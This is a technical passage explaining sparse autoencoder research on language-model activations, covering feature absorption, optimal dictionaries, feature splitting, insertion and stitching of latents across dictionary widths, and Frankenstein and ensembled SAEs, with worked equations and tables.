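An SAE can also use fewer active latents when one property implies another. For example, every occurrence of the word "short" is a word that starts with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes how the latent for "short" can include the "starts with S" direction in its own decoder direction, while the general "starts with S" latent stops firing on "short". The general latent then looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it has exceptions that its typical examples don't reveal.

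The mechanism is easy to follow with two features at right angles, a general one $g$ and a specific one $s$ that never occurs without $g$. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete):

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General | $g - \delta s$ | $g$ |
| Specific | $s$ | $s + \delta g$ |

When only $g$ is present, the general latent fires with strength 1 and the specific one does not fire. When both are present, the general latent fires with strength $1 - \delta$ and the specific one with strength 1. The output is then $(1-\delta)g + s + \delta g = g + s$, so the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. The activations add up to $2 - \delta$, which is lowest when absorption is complete and the general latent no longer fires.

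Chanin and colleagues' proof lets the specific latent's decoder direction grow longer than 1, but the training of Bloom's SAEs doesn't allow this. With the length fixed, the specific latent must fire more strongly, and the sum of the activations becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$. This sum still falls throughout, from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so the conclusion still holds. The reduction is the same as for the blue square.

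Chanin and colleagues saw this pattern in a toy SAE with four latents, trained on four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only together with another, more general feature, the dependent feature's latent learned the sum of the two directions, and the general feature's latent stopped firing when both were present.

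Partial absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is imperfect. When the specific feature occurred with the general one 95 percent of the time, the general latent still fired if both were present, but with a strength of 0.67. Variation in the general feature's strength also led to partial absorption. In that case the general latent keeps firing weakly as a correction, because the specific latent cannot adjust the proportions of the two directions.

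The "short" example comes from Google's Gemma 2 2B. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, one latent identifies words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1), but it does not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its decoder direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing this latent greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but removing everything except its "starts with S" component had no significant effect. This is good evidence that, at least for this word, the model's spelling information passes through a latent whose label would not mention spelling.

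Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only when the general latents do not activate at all and a single other latent dominates. They did not study GPT-2 small, but a more general theory has been tested on that model.

### What an optimal dictionary can contain

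Dorrell (2026) asks in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* which dictionaries could be optimal at all. The analysis removes the encoder and lets the activations $z$ take whatever non-negative values minimise the loss:

$$\min_{W,\,z,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\|Wz + b - x\|_2^2 + 2\lambda \|z\|_1\right], \qquad z \ge 0,\quad \|w_d\|_2 = 1$$

Here $W$ contains the decoder directions $w_d$ and $b$ is a bias. Any oddities in the solutions must come from the objective or the data, because there is no encoder.

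At an optimum, no small change to the activations can lower the loss. Dorrell derives from this a condition on all the latents jointly. For two latents $j$ and $k$ that are sometimes both off, it reduces to

$$1 - \cos\theta_{jk} \;\le\; \frac{\text{highest activation of } j \text{ while } k \text{ is off}}{\text{average activation of } j}$$

where $\theta_{jk}$ is the angle between their decoder directions. Suppose $j$ is "labrador", $k$ is "dog", and "labrador" never fires without "dog". The right-hand side is then zero, so the cosine must be 1 and the two directions must be identical. Two different latents can therefore never form a strict hierarchy in an optimal dictionary. An optimal latent does not turn on only while another is active.

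Training favours these latents for the same reason it produces absorption. Whenever "labrador" fires, "dog" fires too, so an SAE can lower the activation of "dog" a little and tilt the direction of "labrador" to make up for it. This reduces the L1 penalty without making any activation negative. If "labrador" sometimes fired without "dog", the same change would require a negative activation of "dog" on those inputs, and SAE activations can't be negative.

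A dictionary can resolve an unstable hierarchy in two ways. In splitting, it gives every breed its own latent and drops "dog". In absorption, it keeps "dog" only for dogs that no breed latent covers. Both turn the hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories, which satisfy the condition if their directions are orthogonal and some inputs belong to none of them.

What a latent learns also depends on which features the dictionary leaves out. If a dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" direction contains some of the "labrador" direction, however different the two are in the network. Narrow dictionaries are therefore not cleaner. *Broken Latents* gives an extreme example, in which an SAE with a single latent was trained on a general feature, two specific features that imply it, and an unrelated feature. The latent mixed the general feature with both specific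 ones. GPT2-768's single weekday latent, which lies near the mean of the day latents, could be a similar mixture even if the model has a separate weekday feature.

Dorrell tested the condition on Bloom's earlier SAE for layer 8, which has 24,576 latents. About 3,700 of them were active on more than 0.5 percent of a sample of 65,024 tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition, nor did any of the 77 million pairs at a lower cutoff of 0.2 percent. The test can detect violations, since the same SAE applied to layer 4 produced 146 violating pairs. However, it is lenient, because a pair may pass if the specific latent fires without the general one on a single token. It also excludes nearly two thirds of the latents, even at the lower cutoff, because they fire too rarely. The result rules out strict hierarchies among the more frequent latents, but near-hierarchies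 remain possible.

If this explanation is right, each of the three all-day latents in GPT2-98304 should be inactive on at least some tokens where a single-day latent fires. The published counts of calendar latents do not show whether this happens.

### Where splitting would end

Dorrell also shows that, with enough latents, the best dictionary activates at most one per input. If an input activates two latents with different directions, a new latent pointing straight at the input can give the same reconstruction with less total activation, because the sum of two such vectors is shorter than their combined lengths. The blue-square saving therefore applies to any such pair.

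Two inputs can then share a latent only if they lie on the same ray from the bias. Inputs within a distance $\lambda$ of the bias need no latent, because the penalty would outweigh the improvement. The remaining inputs need one latent per ray. When $\lambda$ is small, the bias sits at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all inputs.

Splitting stops early when the data have few rays. A quantity that varies along a single line has at most two rays, one on each side of the bias, so using more than two latents with opposite directions brings no improvement. Dorrell uses this to explain why SAEs for Gemma 2 represent some frequently active quantities with a pair of opposite latents.

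The activations of a language model vary in far more ways, and for them the limit is close to one latent per distinct activation. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe such a dictionary for GPT-2 small, with one entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, it would have about 10⁶⁰² entries. Its L0 would be 1, a perfect score for sparsity, but it would explain nothing because it would only list the data.

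Under Dorrell's objective, a dictionary of unlimited size would return whole activations, not the idealised set of features that Bricken and colleagues conjectured. Their conjecture might still describe a plateau at moderate widths, with splitting resuming later, but the objective gives no reason to expect one.

GPT2-98304 is far from the limit, with about 3,000 training tokens per latent. By Dorrell's test, a dictionary could still gain from more latents if any input lies further than $\lambda$ from its reconstruction. For Bloom's SAE with 24,576 latents, $\lambda$ is about 2.3 in these units, while the errors along the largest residual directions alone have a standard deviation of about 3. More latents should therefore keep lowering the loss, as they do in the width series. The test may also explain why the feature count in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* levelled off under a stronger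 penalty but kept growing under a weak one, since with a larger $\lambda$ the errors must be larger before adding a latent lowers the loss.

Splitting is therefore weak evidence about how a model organises a concept. Suppose GPT-2 small had a general weekday feature and a separate feature for each day. A wide enough optimal dictionary would replace these with seven latents, each combining the weekday direction with the direction for one day. The dictionary would also have seven latents if the model had only seven unrelated day features. Dorrell makes the same point about base64, where splitting might seem to show that the network has no general base64 feature. A split does show that the activations differ between the cases, because two latents with the same direction have no advantage over one. Experiments on the model are needed to find out whether it uses that difference or keeps it in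 a separate unit.

### Curved concepts

Every point on a circle around the bias lies on its own ray from the bias. Training therefore has a second reason to split a concept that the model represents along a curve, even if no properties combine and none implies another. Bhalla and colleagues explain that latents can tile the curve once the dictionary devotes more of them to it than it needs to span the curve's subspace, which is a plane for a flat circle.

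Tiling could crowd out other features. Michaud and colleagues assume that an SAE spends each latent where it lowers the loss most. The frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a curved feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features that an SAE finds grows in proportion to its width. If $\beta$ is smaller, new latents mostly go to ever finer tiling of common curves. The number of features found then grows only as

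$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

for an SAE with $N$ latents, so the share of latents that find something new shrinks towards zero. In one simulation, only the most common feature was curved and all the others were simple. An SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

Whether real SAEs behave this way depends on the shapes of the curves and on how often features occur, and nobody knows either for a language model. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, the loss for some shapes levelled off only after the SAE had used thousands of latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs did not tile and the loss levelled off early.

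The encoder is a likely reason. A latent fires when the activation's extent along its encoder direction exceeds a threshold. To fire on even one point at distance 0.5, the latent needs a threshold below 0.5. It then also fires on points at distance 2 that lie as much as 75 degrees to either side, so it cannot be confined to a narrow arc. Dorrell's idealised problem has no encoder, and its solution would keep splitting such data. If the model's curved features vary in strength, as the weekday circle in GPT-2 small does, real SAEs may split them much less than the theory allows.

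Bhalla and colleagues suggest that some of the known differences between training runs arise because SAEs can tile the same curve in different, equally good ways. The way an SAE divides a curve can also depend as much on the sparsity set in training as on the curve. In their experiments with known curves in 128 dimensions, an SAE with 512 latents described each curve most compactly when about four latents were active per input, which was the number of curves in each input. With fewer active latents, the curves broke up across unrelated groups, and with more, many redundant latents fired at every point.

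### Training may miss the optimum

These arguments all concern the lowest loss a dictionary could reach, and training may not reach it. Plascencia's experiment, in which none of 200 SAEs recovered a known dictionary, also tested the prediction about hierarchies. The data combined 256 features in 64 dimensions, with up to eight present in an average input. In some runs, up to half of the features could occur only together with a parent feature. For one such pair taken alone, theory predicts that the optimal dictionary has one latent for the parent and another for the parent and child combined, as in complete absorption.

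No latent in any of the 200 SAEs matched a merged pair, even when every feature belonged to a parent–child pair. Plascencia continued training 20 of the SAEs for twice as long and saw almost no change. Another 3,300 runs used the more usual method of training on small random batches and covered all 165 combinations of settings. They also produced no full recovery and no merged pair. Increasing the number of latents from 256 to 512 helped most, but it raised the share of features recovered only from 0.1 to 3.6 percent.

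The data may partly explain this. Each child feature appeared in only one in 1,024 inputs, compared with one in 32 for the others, and the benefit of absorption is proportional to how often parent and child occur together. The definition of a merged latent was also strict, allowing exactly two features and very little deviation. Chanin and colleagues, who did find absorption in toy SAEs, used four features with ample room for all of them.

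Plascencia's SAEs are also much less sparse than Bloom's. The ones with 256 latents had between 75 and 123 of them active on an average input, or at least 29 percent, while the share in Bloom's width series is never above 5 percent. Bloom's SAEs may therefore be closer to the optimum that the theory describes, but for GPT-2 small the main direct evidence of this is Dorrell's lenient test.

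## Does a wider dictionary find things that a narrower one missed?

Many of the extra latents in a wider SAE could be like the "blue square" latent, which makes the description sparser without improving the reconstruction. Others could represent something that a narrower SAE fails to reconstruct. Bussmann and Leask used an insertion test to distinguish the two. They added the latents of GPT2-1536 to GPT2-768 one at a time and measured how the narrower SAE's MSE changed.

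An inserted latent keeps its own encoder, so it fires on the same tokens with the same strength as in its original SAE. The narrow SAE's own latents don't change. The two SAEs have slightly different decoder biases, so the combined SAE uses their average, weighted by the number of latents from each. Averaging hardly affects the result, because the biases in the width series have cosine similarities of at least 0.997, and Leask and colleagues found that swapping them made almost no difference to the error. A change in MSE therefore comes from the inserted latent.

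### When an extra latent lowers the error

Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the residual, the part of the activation that the narrow SAE fails to reconstruct. If the new latent fires with strength $f$ and has the unit-length decoder direction $d$, the residual becomes $e - fd$, and the squared error changes by

$$\|e - fd\|^2 - \|e\|^2 = f^2 - 2f\,(d \cdot e)$$

This is negative only if $d \cdot e$ is greater than $f/2$, meaning that the amount still missing in the latent's direction must be more than half of what the latent adds. Nothing changes on tokens where the latent does not fire.

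Suppose a property contributes a vector of length 1 to the activation. If the narrow SAE reconstructs none of it, the squared error is 1, and adding a latent that fires with strength 0.9 reduces the error to 0.01. But if the narrow SAE already has a latent that reconstructs 0.9 of the property, the error is already 0.01. Adding a copy that also fires with strength 0.9 brings the total to 1.8 and raises the error to 0.64, because neither latent fires less to compensate for the other.

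Most cases lie between these two. Suppose the narrow SAE covers the property with a latent whose direction has cosine similarity $c$ with $d$, and this latent fires with strength $c$, which minimizes the error. This leaves $1 - c^2$ missing along $d$. Inserting a latent that fires with strength 1 along $d$ changes the squared error by $2c^2 - 1$, so it reduces the error if $c$ is below $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

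The break-even point is higher if the L1 penalty has weakened the activations. It is 0.78 if both latents fire at 90 percent of their ideal strength. At two thirds of the ideal strength, even an exact copy does not raise the error, and below two thirds it lowers the error. The similarity also doesn't matter on tokens where the narrow SAE's latent does not fire.

### Novel and reconstruction latents

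Testing every combination of latents from two SAEs would take too much computation, so Bussmann and Leask looked for a way to predict which latents add something. For each latent of GPT2-1536, they computed the cosine similarity with each of the narrow SAE's 768 decoder directions and kept the highest value. Many latents scored close to 1, and the rest formed a long tail of lower scores.

Bussmann and Leask call a latent novel if its highest similarity is at most 0.7, and a reconstruction latent if it is above 0.7. They chose this threshold "somewhat arbitrarily", because it is roughly where most latents change from lowering the MSE to raising it. It is also close to the 0.71 of the idealised calculation, but it is not a universal constant, since Leask and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.4 for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The insertion test gave these counts:

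| Latents of GPT2-1536 | Lower the MSE | Raise the MSE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (similarity at most 0.7) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction (similarity above 0.7) | 281 | 598 | 879 |

The threshold correctly predicts the direction of the change for 1,226 of the 1,536 latents, or 80 percent. Guessing that every latent lowers the MSE would be right for 59 percent. The 80 percent somewhat overstates the threshold's accuracy, because Bussmann and Leask chose the threshold after looking at the same latents.

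The prediction is much more reliable for novel latents than for reconstruction latents. Only 4 percent of the novel latents raise the MSE, but 32 percent of the reconstruction latents, which are supposedly redundant, lower it. Some of these 281 latents may have a counterpart in the narrow SAE with a similar direction that fires on different tokens. Others may improve the reconstruction without representing anything new, by making up for activations that the L1 penalty has weakened. The counts do not distinguish between these cases.

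A latent that raises the MSE may also carry new information. Suppose a "Monday" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the narrow SAE's general weekday latent. The weekday latent leaves 19 percent of the Monday vector's squared length unexplained, and this remainder distinguishes Monday from the other days. But adding the Monday latent raises the squared error by 0.62, because most of what it adds is already in the reconstruction. The 598 latents that raise the MSE could therefore include many finer versions of broad latents. To avoid counting the shared part twice, Leask and colleagues replace the narrow SAE's counterparts with these latents instead of adding them alongside.

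Cosine similarity can also make a redundant latent look novel. A latent that combines three properties at right angles has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if the narrow SAE already had a separate latent for every property. But inserting it would raise the MSE, unless the narrow SAE reconstructed the three properties poorly. Since only 29 novel latents raised the MSE, such combinations can make up only a small part of the novel group for this pair of SAEs.

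In their post's summary, Bussmann and Leask give the share of novel latents as about 35 percent, but 657 of 1,536 is 43 percent. They do not explain the difference. If each latent of GPT2-768 has at least one counterpart among the 879 reconstruction latents in GPT2-1536, at most 111 of the 879 are extra versions of old latents. Most of the 768 latents added in this first doubling would then represent new directions, and only a small share would come from splitting.

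### The "make sure" latent

One of the novel latents in GPT2-1536 fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in GPT2-768 is a latent for words such as "suggest" and "note" (similarity 0.352). The next closest are a latent for "surely" and "no doubt" (0.301) and one for "protect" and "security" (0.299). If these three directions were at right angles to one another, they could together account for at most 30 percent of the squared length of the "make sure" direction.

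Bussmann and Leask compared the reconstruction error of both SAEs on tokens where the latent fires and tokens where it does not:

| SAE | MSE where the latent is inactive | MSE where it is active | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-768 | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |
| GPT2-1536 | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |

Both SAEs do worse on "make sure", so these tokens are harder to reconstruct with or without a latent for the phrase. But the extra error is twice as large in the narrow SAE, which has no such latent. If the tokens were harder by the same proportion for both SAEs, the narrow SAE's extra error would be about 0.36 instead of 0.589. Bussmann and Leask found a similar pattern when they averaged over all 657 novel latents.

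This comparison is weaker evidence than the insertion test because GPT2-1536 may have other latents that help on the same tokens. But it shows where the narrow SAE's errors are concentrated, which a single change in overall MSE doesn't show.

GPT2-768 may still be able to express the "make sure" direction. It has as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, so its decoder directions could add up to any vector if combined in the right positive and negative amounts. But SAE activations cannot be negative, and only about 35 latents are active on a token. "Missing" therefore means missing from the SAE's sparse description, even if the decoder directions span the whole space.

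### Adding all the novel latents

When Bussmann and Leask added all 657 novel latents to GPT2-768, its MSE fell by almost 10 percent, from 2.72 to about 2.45. The MSE of GPT2-1536 is 2.22, so the novel latents close about half the gap between the two SAEs.

The combined dictionary has 1,425 latents and an L0 of 53.1, compared with 35.2 for GPT2-768, which means about 18 of the inserted latents are active on an average token. GPT2-1536 has 39.5 active latents per token, so nearly half of them have no close match in GPT2-768. GPT2-768 therefore misses more than rare phrases, though a few very frequent latents could account for much of this activity.

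An SAE with more active latents usually reconstructs better, so the higher L0 could explain the fall in MSE. In reply to a comment on this trade-off, Bussmann and Leask argued that a low L0 is mainly a proxy for interpretable latents, and that moving a latent to another SAE does not make it less interpretable. The reconstruction latents provide a better answer to the objection, because adding them also raises L0 but most of them make the reconstruction worse. A higher L0 is therefore not enough to lower the MSE unless the added latents capture information that was missing.

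The combined SAE is less efficient than GPT2-1536, with a higher L0 and a higher error for a similar number of latents. One reason may be that the narrow SAE's latents already contain parts of the missing features. For example, a "dog" latent may include some of "labrador" when the dictionary has no latent for the breed. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, measured this mixing in an SAE with a single latent. The latent contained about a quarter as much of the specific feature as of the general one. When the two features tended to occur apart, the latent contained a negative amount of the second feature, and when they were independent, it contained none of it.

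The reconstruction term of the loss causes this mixing, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. An SAE with no latent for a feature can lower its average error by including part of that feature in the latents for features that tend to occur with it. Inserting the missing latent then helps less. If an existing latent already supplies a quarter of a feature of length 1, a new latent that fires at full strength lowers the squared error by 0.5 instead of 1. The insertion test may therefore understate how much the narrow SAE misses. Retraining would let the old latents drop their part of the feature.

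Chanin and colleagues observed this in an SAE with 8,192 latents for Gemma 2 2B. They added one latent and continued training, and the new latent came to fire on references to style sheets in HTML. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that links a page to style sheets and other files. So an incomplete dictionary can also distort the features it does include.

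More training at the same width may not fill the gaps. Dorrell also showed that an optimal dictionary can leave a feature in the residual if the feature still varies widely enough while each of the dictionary's latents is off, as a feature independent of the others would. A stronger sparsity penalty makes this condition easier to meet. GPT2-768 could therefore lack a "make sure" latent even if training had found the best possible dictionary of 768 entries.

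### Narrow and wide dictionaries

There is strong evidence that GPT2-768 is incomplete, because hundreds of latents from a wider SAE each improve its reconstruction when added. Leask and colleagues also added novel latents to GPT2-1536, GPT2-3072 and GPT2-6144, each time from the next wider SAE, and the MSE fell on average in every case. They conclude that smaller SAEs miss features that larger ones learn. *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) warns that researchers may therefore be using SAEs that lack features crucial to the task they study.

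However, the tests measure only how well an SAE reconstructs activations. They do not show that GPT-2 small uses each of the missing directions, and some of the novel latents could describe variation that has little effect on its predictions. Still, the model predicts better with the wider SAEs' reconstructions, so at least some of what the narrow ones miss affects its predictions.

GPT2-98304 is harder to judge because the series has no wider SAE from which to take latents. Its reconstruction error is not zero, but the error does not show how many features are missing. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* fitted the following formula to SAEs for GPT-4, where $n$ is the width and $k$ is the number of active latents:

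$$L(n, k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second, $B(k)$, does not depend on width. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes $B(k)$ as the variance that no dictionary can capture with $k$ active latents. With the published coefficients and 44 active latents, about the L0 of GPT2-98304, $B(k)$ is 19 percent of the variance of GPT-4's activations.

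Bloom's series may have a similar floor. Each time the dictionary doubles in width, MSE falls by about 29 percent less, on average, than it did at the previous doubling. If that continued indefinitely, the error would level off just below 1.0, compared with 1.14 for GPT2-98304. This extrapolation is rough because the last few falls are irregular and L0 varies somewhat. It also applies only to how real SAEs improve over the widths that researchers have tried, since an ideal dictionary of unlimited size could have a latent for every input and so would have no floor.

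Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the remaining error using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Wide and narrow SAEs had the largest errors on the same tokens. The researchers split the error into a part that a linear function of the activation could predict and one that it could not. In middle layers, at a fixed L0, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew. New SAEs trained on this part reconstructed it less well than SAEs trained on the predictable part did theirs, and their latents were harder to interpret. The features that a wider dictionary would add therefore seem to lie mostly in the predictable part. If the same holds for GPT-2 small, only some of the error of GPT2-98304 comes from missing features.

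Still, there are good reasons to expect that GPT2-98304 misses some features. The last doubling in width still lowered the error, and there is no clear reason why this should stop at 98,304 latents. In Chanin and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B, adding 64 latents to an SAE and continuing training removed parts of the new directions from the old latents at every width tested, up to 65,536, though the effect was much larger at 4,096 latents and below. In Michaud and colleagues' model of curved features, a very wide dictionary can also leave rare features uncovered.

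A second SAE with 98,304 latents, trained from a different random seed, could directly test whether GPT2-98304 is incomplete too, without a wider dictionary. It would be incomplete if inserting latents from the second SAE lowered its error by more than a correction for weakened activations could explain. Such latents may well exist, since *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of them across seeds. But two SAEs can have different latents and still divide up the same information, so only the change in error would settle the question.

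## Can latents be exchanged between dictionaries of different widths?

Most of a wide SAE's reconstruction latents make a narrow SAE worse if they are only added, so Leask and colleagues remove the overlapping narrow latents at the same time. If this exchange works, the two dictionaries represent much of the same information with different latents, and a researcher can move gradually from one width to the other.

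### Which latents to exchange

The procedure compares every decoder direction in the narrow SAE with every one in the wide SAE, and links each pair whose cosine similarity is above 0.7. Links only ever join a narrow latent to a wide one. Two latents belong to the same group if a chain of links leads from one to the other. A swap deletes all the narrow latents in a group and inserts all the wide ones, which keep their own encoders. After any number of swaps, the reconstruction is

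$$\hat{x} = \alpha\, b_N + (1-\alpha)\, b_W + \sum_{i \in N} f_i(x)\, d_i + \sum_{j \in W} f_j(x)\, d_j, \qquad \alpha = \frac{|N|}{|N| + |W|}$$

Here $N$ is the set of latents kept from the narrow SAE and $W$ is the set taken from the wide one. Each latent adds its decoder direction $d$ with strength $f(x)$, and $b_N$ and $b_W$ are the two SAEs' decoder biases.

As with single insertions, the weighting of the two biases matters little because they are almost identical. The decoder directions need no conversion because both SAEs reconstruct the same 768 numbers.

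### The shapes of the groups

The simplest groups contain one latent from each SAE, such as the two "with" latents in GPT2-768 and GPT2-1536. Other groups link one latent in the narrower SAE to several in the wider one, as expected from feature splitting. But some latents in the wider SAE resemble several in the narrower one, and Leask and colleagues suggest that these wider-SAE latents are interpolations or compositions of the narrower SAE's latents.

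If the latents in wider dictionaries arose only through successive splits, each would have a single parent, and the series would form a tree from broad latents to fine ones. A "blue square" latent does not fit such a tree, because it is a special case of both "blue" and "square". The links that Bricken and colleagues drew between their dictionaries did not form a tree either.

Merging also makes the groups larger. In the example with three colours and three shapes, "blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with both "blue" and "square", just enough to link it to each. "Square" also links to "red square", which links to "red", and so on until all six narrow latents and all nine wide ones are in one group. "Blue" then can't be exchanged alone, because the swap has to replace all six narrow latents with all nine wide ones.

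Few such cases can pass the 0.7 threshold. If several directions are at right angles to one another, the squares of a latent's cosine similarities with them add up to at most 1, so at most two of the similarities can exceed 0.7, and those two must be almost equal. A latent in the wider dictionary with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to two narrow latents links only to the first, so it looks like an ordinary product of splitting. A latent in the narrower dictionary that splits evenly into three directions at right angles has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so the procedure finds no link and counts all three as novel. The groups therefore probably understate both composition and splitting.

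A wide latent can also link to two narrow latents without combining them. If two narrow latents have a similarity of 0.8 with each other, a wide latent that exactly copies one of them links to both. The graph does not distinguish this case from a real composition.

### From 768 to 12,288 latents

Leask and colleagues used the procedure to move from GPT2-768 to GPT2-12288 by way of the three widths in between. At each transition, they first added the wide SAE's novel latents one at a time, then swapped the groups. Bussmann and Leask describe doing the swaps in order of cosine similarity. To end with exactly the wide SAE, the exchange must also remove any narrow latents that have no counterpart. The published figures for the first transition are:

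| Stage | Latents | L0 | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-768 | 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| With all novel latents added | 1,425 | 53.1 | about 2.45 |
| GPT2-1536, after all swaps | 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |

The swaps increase the number of latents but lower L0 by 13.6, as expected if the sparsity penalty favours finer and composed latents. They also lower the MSE by about 0.23, almost as much as the novel latents do. The wide SAE's reconstruction latents therefore carry some information that the narrow SAE does not represent.

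Stopping the exchange at any point leaves a working SAE, so there are many possible dictionaries between any two widths. Their existence alone is weak evidence against a unique feature list, because the mixed dictionaries need not be equally good. The mixed dictionary in the middle row of the table has a higher L0 and a higher error than GPT2-1536, with only slightly fewer latents.

### Why most swaps raise the error

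The published accounts seem to conflict. Leask and colleagues report that both phases improve reconstruction on average, but they write in their appendix that swapping generally increases the MSE while almost always lowering L0. Bussmann and Leask also found that most individual swaps raise the MSE. In the abstract of their earlier workshop paper, however, Leask and colleagues make a stronger claim than improvement on average, describing the interpolation as having "monotonically decreasing reconstruction error".

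The MSE can fall overall even if most individual swaps raise it. If 90 out of 100 swaps each raised the MSE by 0.001 and the other ten each lowered it by 0.032, the total change would be −0.23, about the same as in the first transition. The appendix plot of individual swaps leaves out outliers, so it would not show a few large improvements like these.

The effects of swaps also do not simply add up. If $e$ is the current residual and two swaps change the reconstruction by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the squared error changes by

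$$\big(\|\Delta_1\|^2 - 2\,e\cdot\Delta_1\big) + \big(\|\Delta_2\|^2 - 2\,e\cdot\Delta_2\big) + 2\,\Delta_1\cdot\Delta_2$$

Each expression in brackets is the effect of one swap alone. The last term is negative when the swaps move the reconstruction in partly opposite directions, so two swaps can improve the reconstruction together even if each makes it worse alone.

The same applies to a swap made after novel latents have been inserted. Suppose the narrow SAE has no "labrador" latent, and its "dog" latent includes a quarter of the "labrador" direction to compensate. On a token about labradors, replacing this latent with a pure "dog" latent removes that quarter and raises the squared error from 0.56 to 1. But if the researcher has already added a "labrador" latent that fires at full strength, the quarter is surplus, and the same replacement lowers the error from 0.06 to 0. Inserting novel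 latents first, as the interpolation does, therefore favours the swaps. This can explain the conflict only if the individual swaps were measured in narrow SAEs without the novel latents. A few large improvements could explain it in either case.

"On average" is therefore the safer description. Error falls from one stage in the table to the next, but swapping a single group will probably make the SAE sparser and its reconstruction slightly worse.

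### Frankenstein SAEs

At any one width, an SAE may split some features too finely and still lack some rare ones. A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's post suggested that the most useful dictionary might therefore combine latents from several widths. Bussmann and Leask had built such dictionaries, which they call Frankenstein SAEs. They started with GPT2-768 and went through the wider SAEs in order of size, adding every latent whose cosine similarity with all the latents collected so far was below 0.7. They then retrained the decoder on 100 million tokens and left the encoders unchanged.

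A Frankenstein SAE with 40,214 latents reconstructs better than GPT2-98304, which has more than twice as many. Its latents come from the seven SAEs up to GPT2-49152, which together have 97,536 latents, slightly fewer than GPT2-98304. But the seven took longer to train, at least 13 hours in total if none was faster than the narrowest, compared with just over seven hours for GPT2-98304.

The lower error comes with a much higher L0. With 10,485 latents, a Frankenstein SAE has an L0 of 109.7, compared with 43.9 for GPT2-12288. L0 rises because the construction only adds latents and never makes the swaps that would reduce it.

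Performance starts to degrade if the novel latents come from too many widths and the decoder isn't retrained. Each new latent may have a cosine similarity of up to 0.7 with an earlier one, and these overlaps accumulate. For example, if three latents each have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with some direction and all fire with a strength of 1, together they add 1.8 along that direction, even if the activation's component along it is only 1.

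Retraining also complicates the comparison with GPT2-98304. Because the encoders are fixed, the L1 penalty is constant, and the extra training optimizes only reconstruction. This may partly compensate for activations that the penalty had shrunk, especially if the decoder directions can change length. Giving the decoder of GPT2-98304 the same extra training would show how much of the improvement comes from the choice of latents.

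The retrained latents may not be quite the same as the original units, either. Bussmann and Leask say the new decoder directions are very similar to the old ones, and that even the less similar ones keep a clear and similar meaning. One of their examples has a cosine similarity of 0.73 with its original and still promotes mostly the same next tokens. However, 0.73 is barely above the threshold for treating latents from different SAEs as counterparts, and only 53 percent of the new direction's squared length lies along the old one.

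The contents of a Frankenstein SAE depend on the order of construction, so it is not a canonical list. Starting from the narrowest SAE keeps broad latents and excludes finer versions that resemble them, while starting from the widest would do the reverse.

### The dispute over L0

Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that an ordinary SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty would also have a lower MSE and a higher L0. The commenter who proposed combining widths asked them to judge SAEs by the frontier, the lowest error at each L0, and they agreed that stitching may not be a good way to improve it. But a few tentative experiments suggested that a stitched SAE could be a good starting point for full retraining.

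The post again defends the Frankenstein SAEs by arguing that L0 is mainly a proxy for interpretability, and that stitching should not reduce interpretability. But it leaves open whether low L0 matters for its own sake, and says these SAEs are probably not very impressive if it does.

The missing comparison is with a single SAE of the same width and L0. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, made a comparison of this kind for three other models. They combined eight SAEs in two ways. In bagging, the SAEs differ only in their random starting weights, and the combined reconstruction is the average of their outputs. In boosting, each SAE learns to reconstruct what the previous ones left over, and the outputs are added. The single SAE had as many latents as each combination, and Gadgil and colleagues aimed for the same L0 as in boosting. The resulting MSE values can be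 compared only within a row:

| Model | Single SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 17.9 | 35.1 | 12.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.4 | 24.7 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 472 | 234 | 47 |

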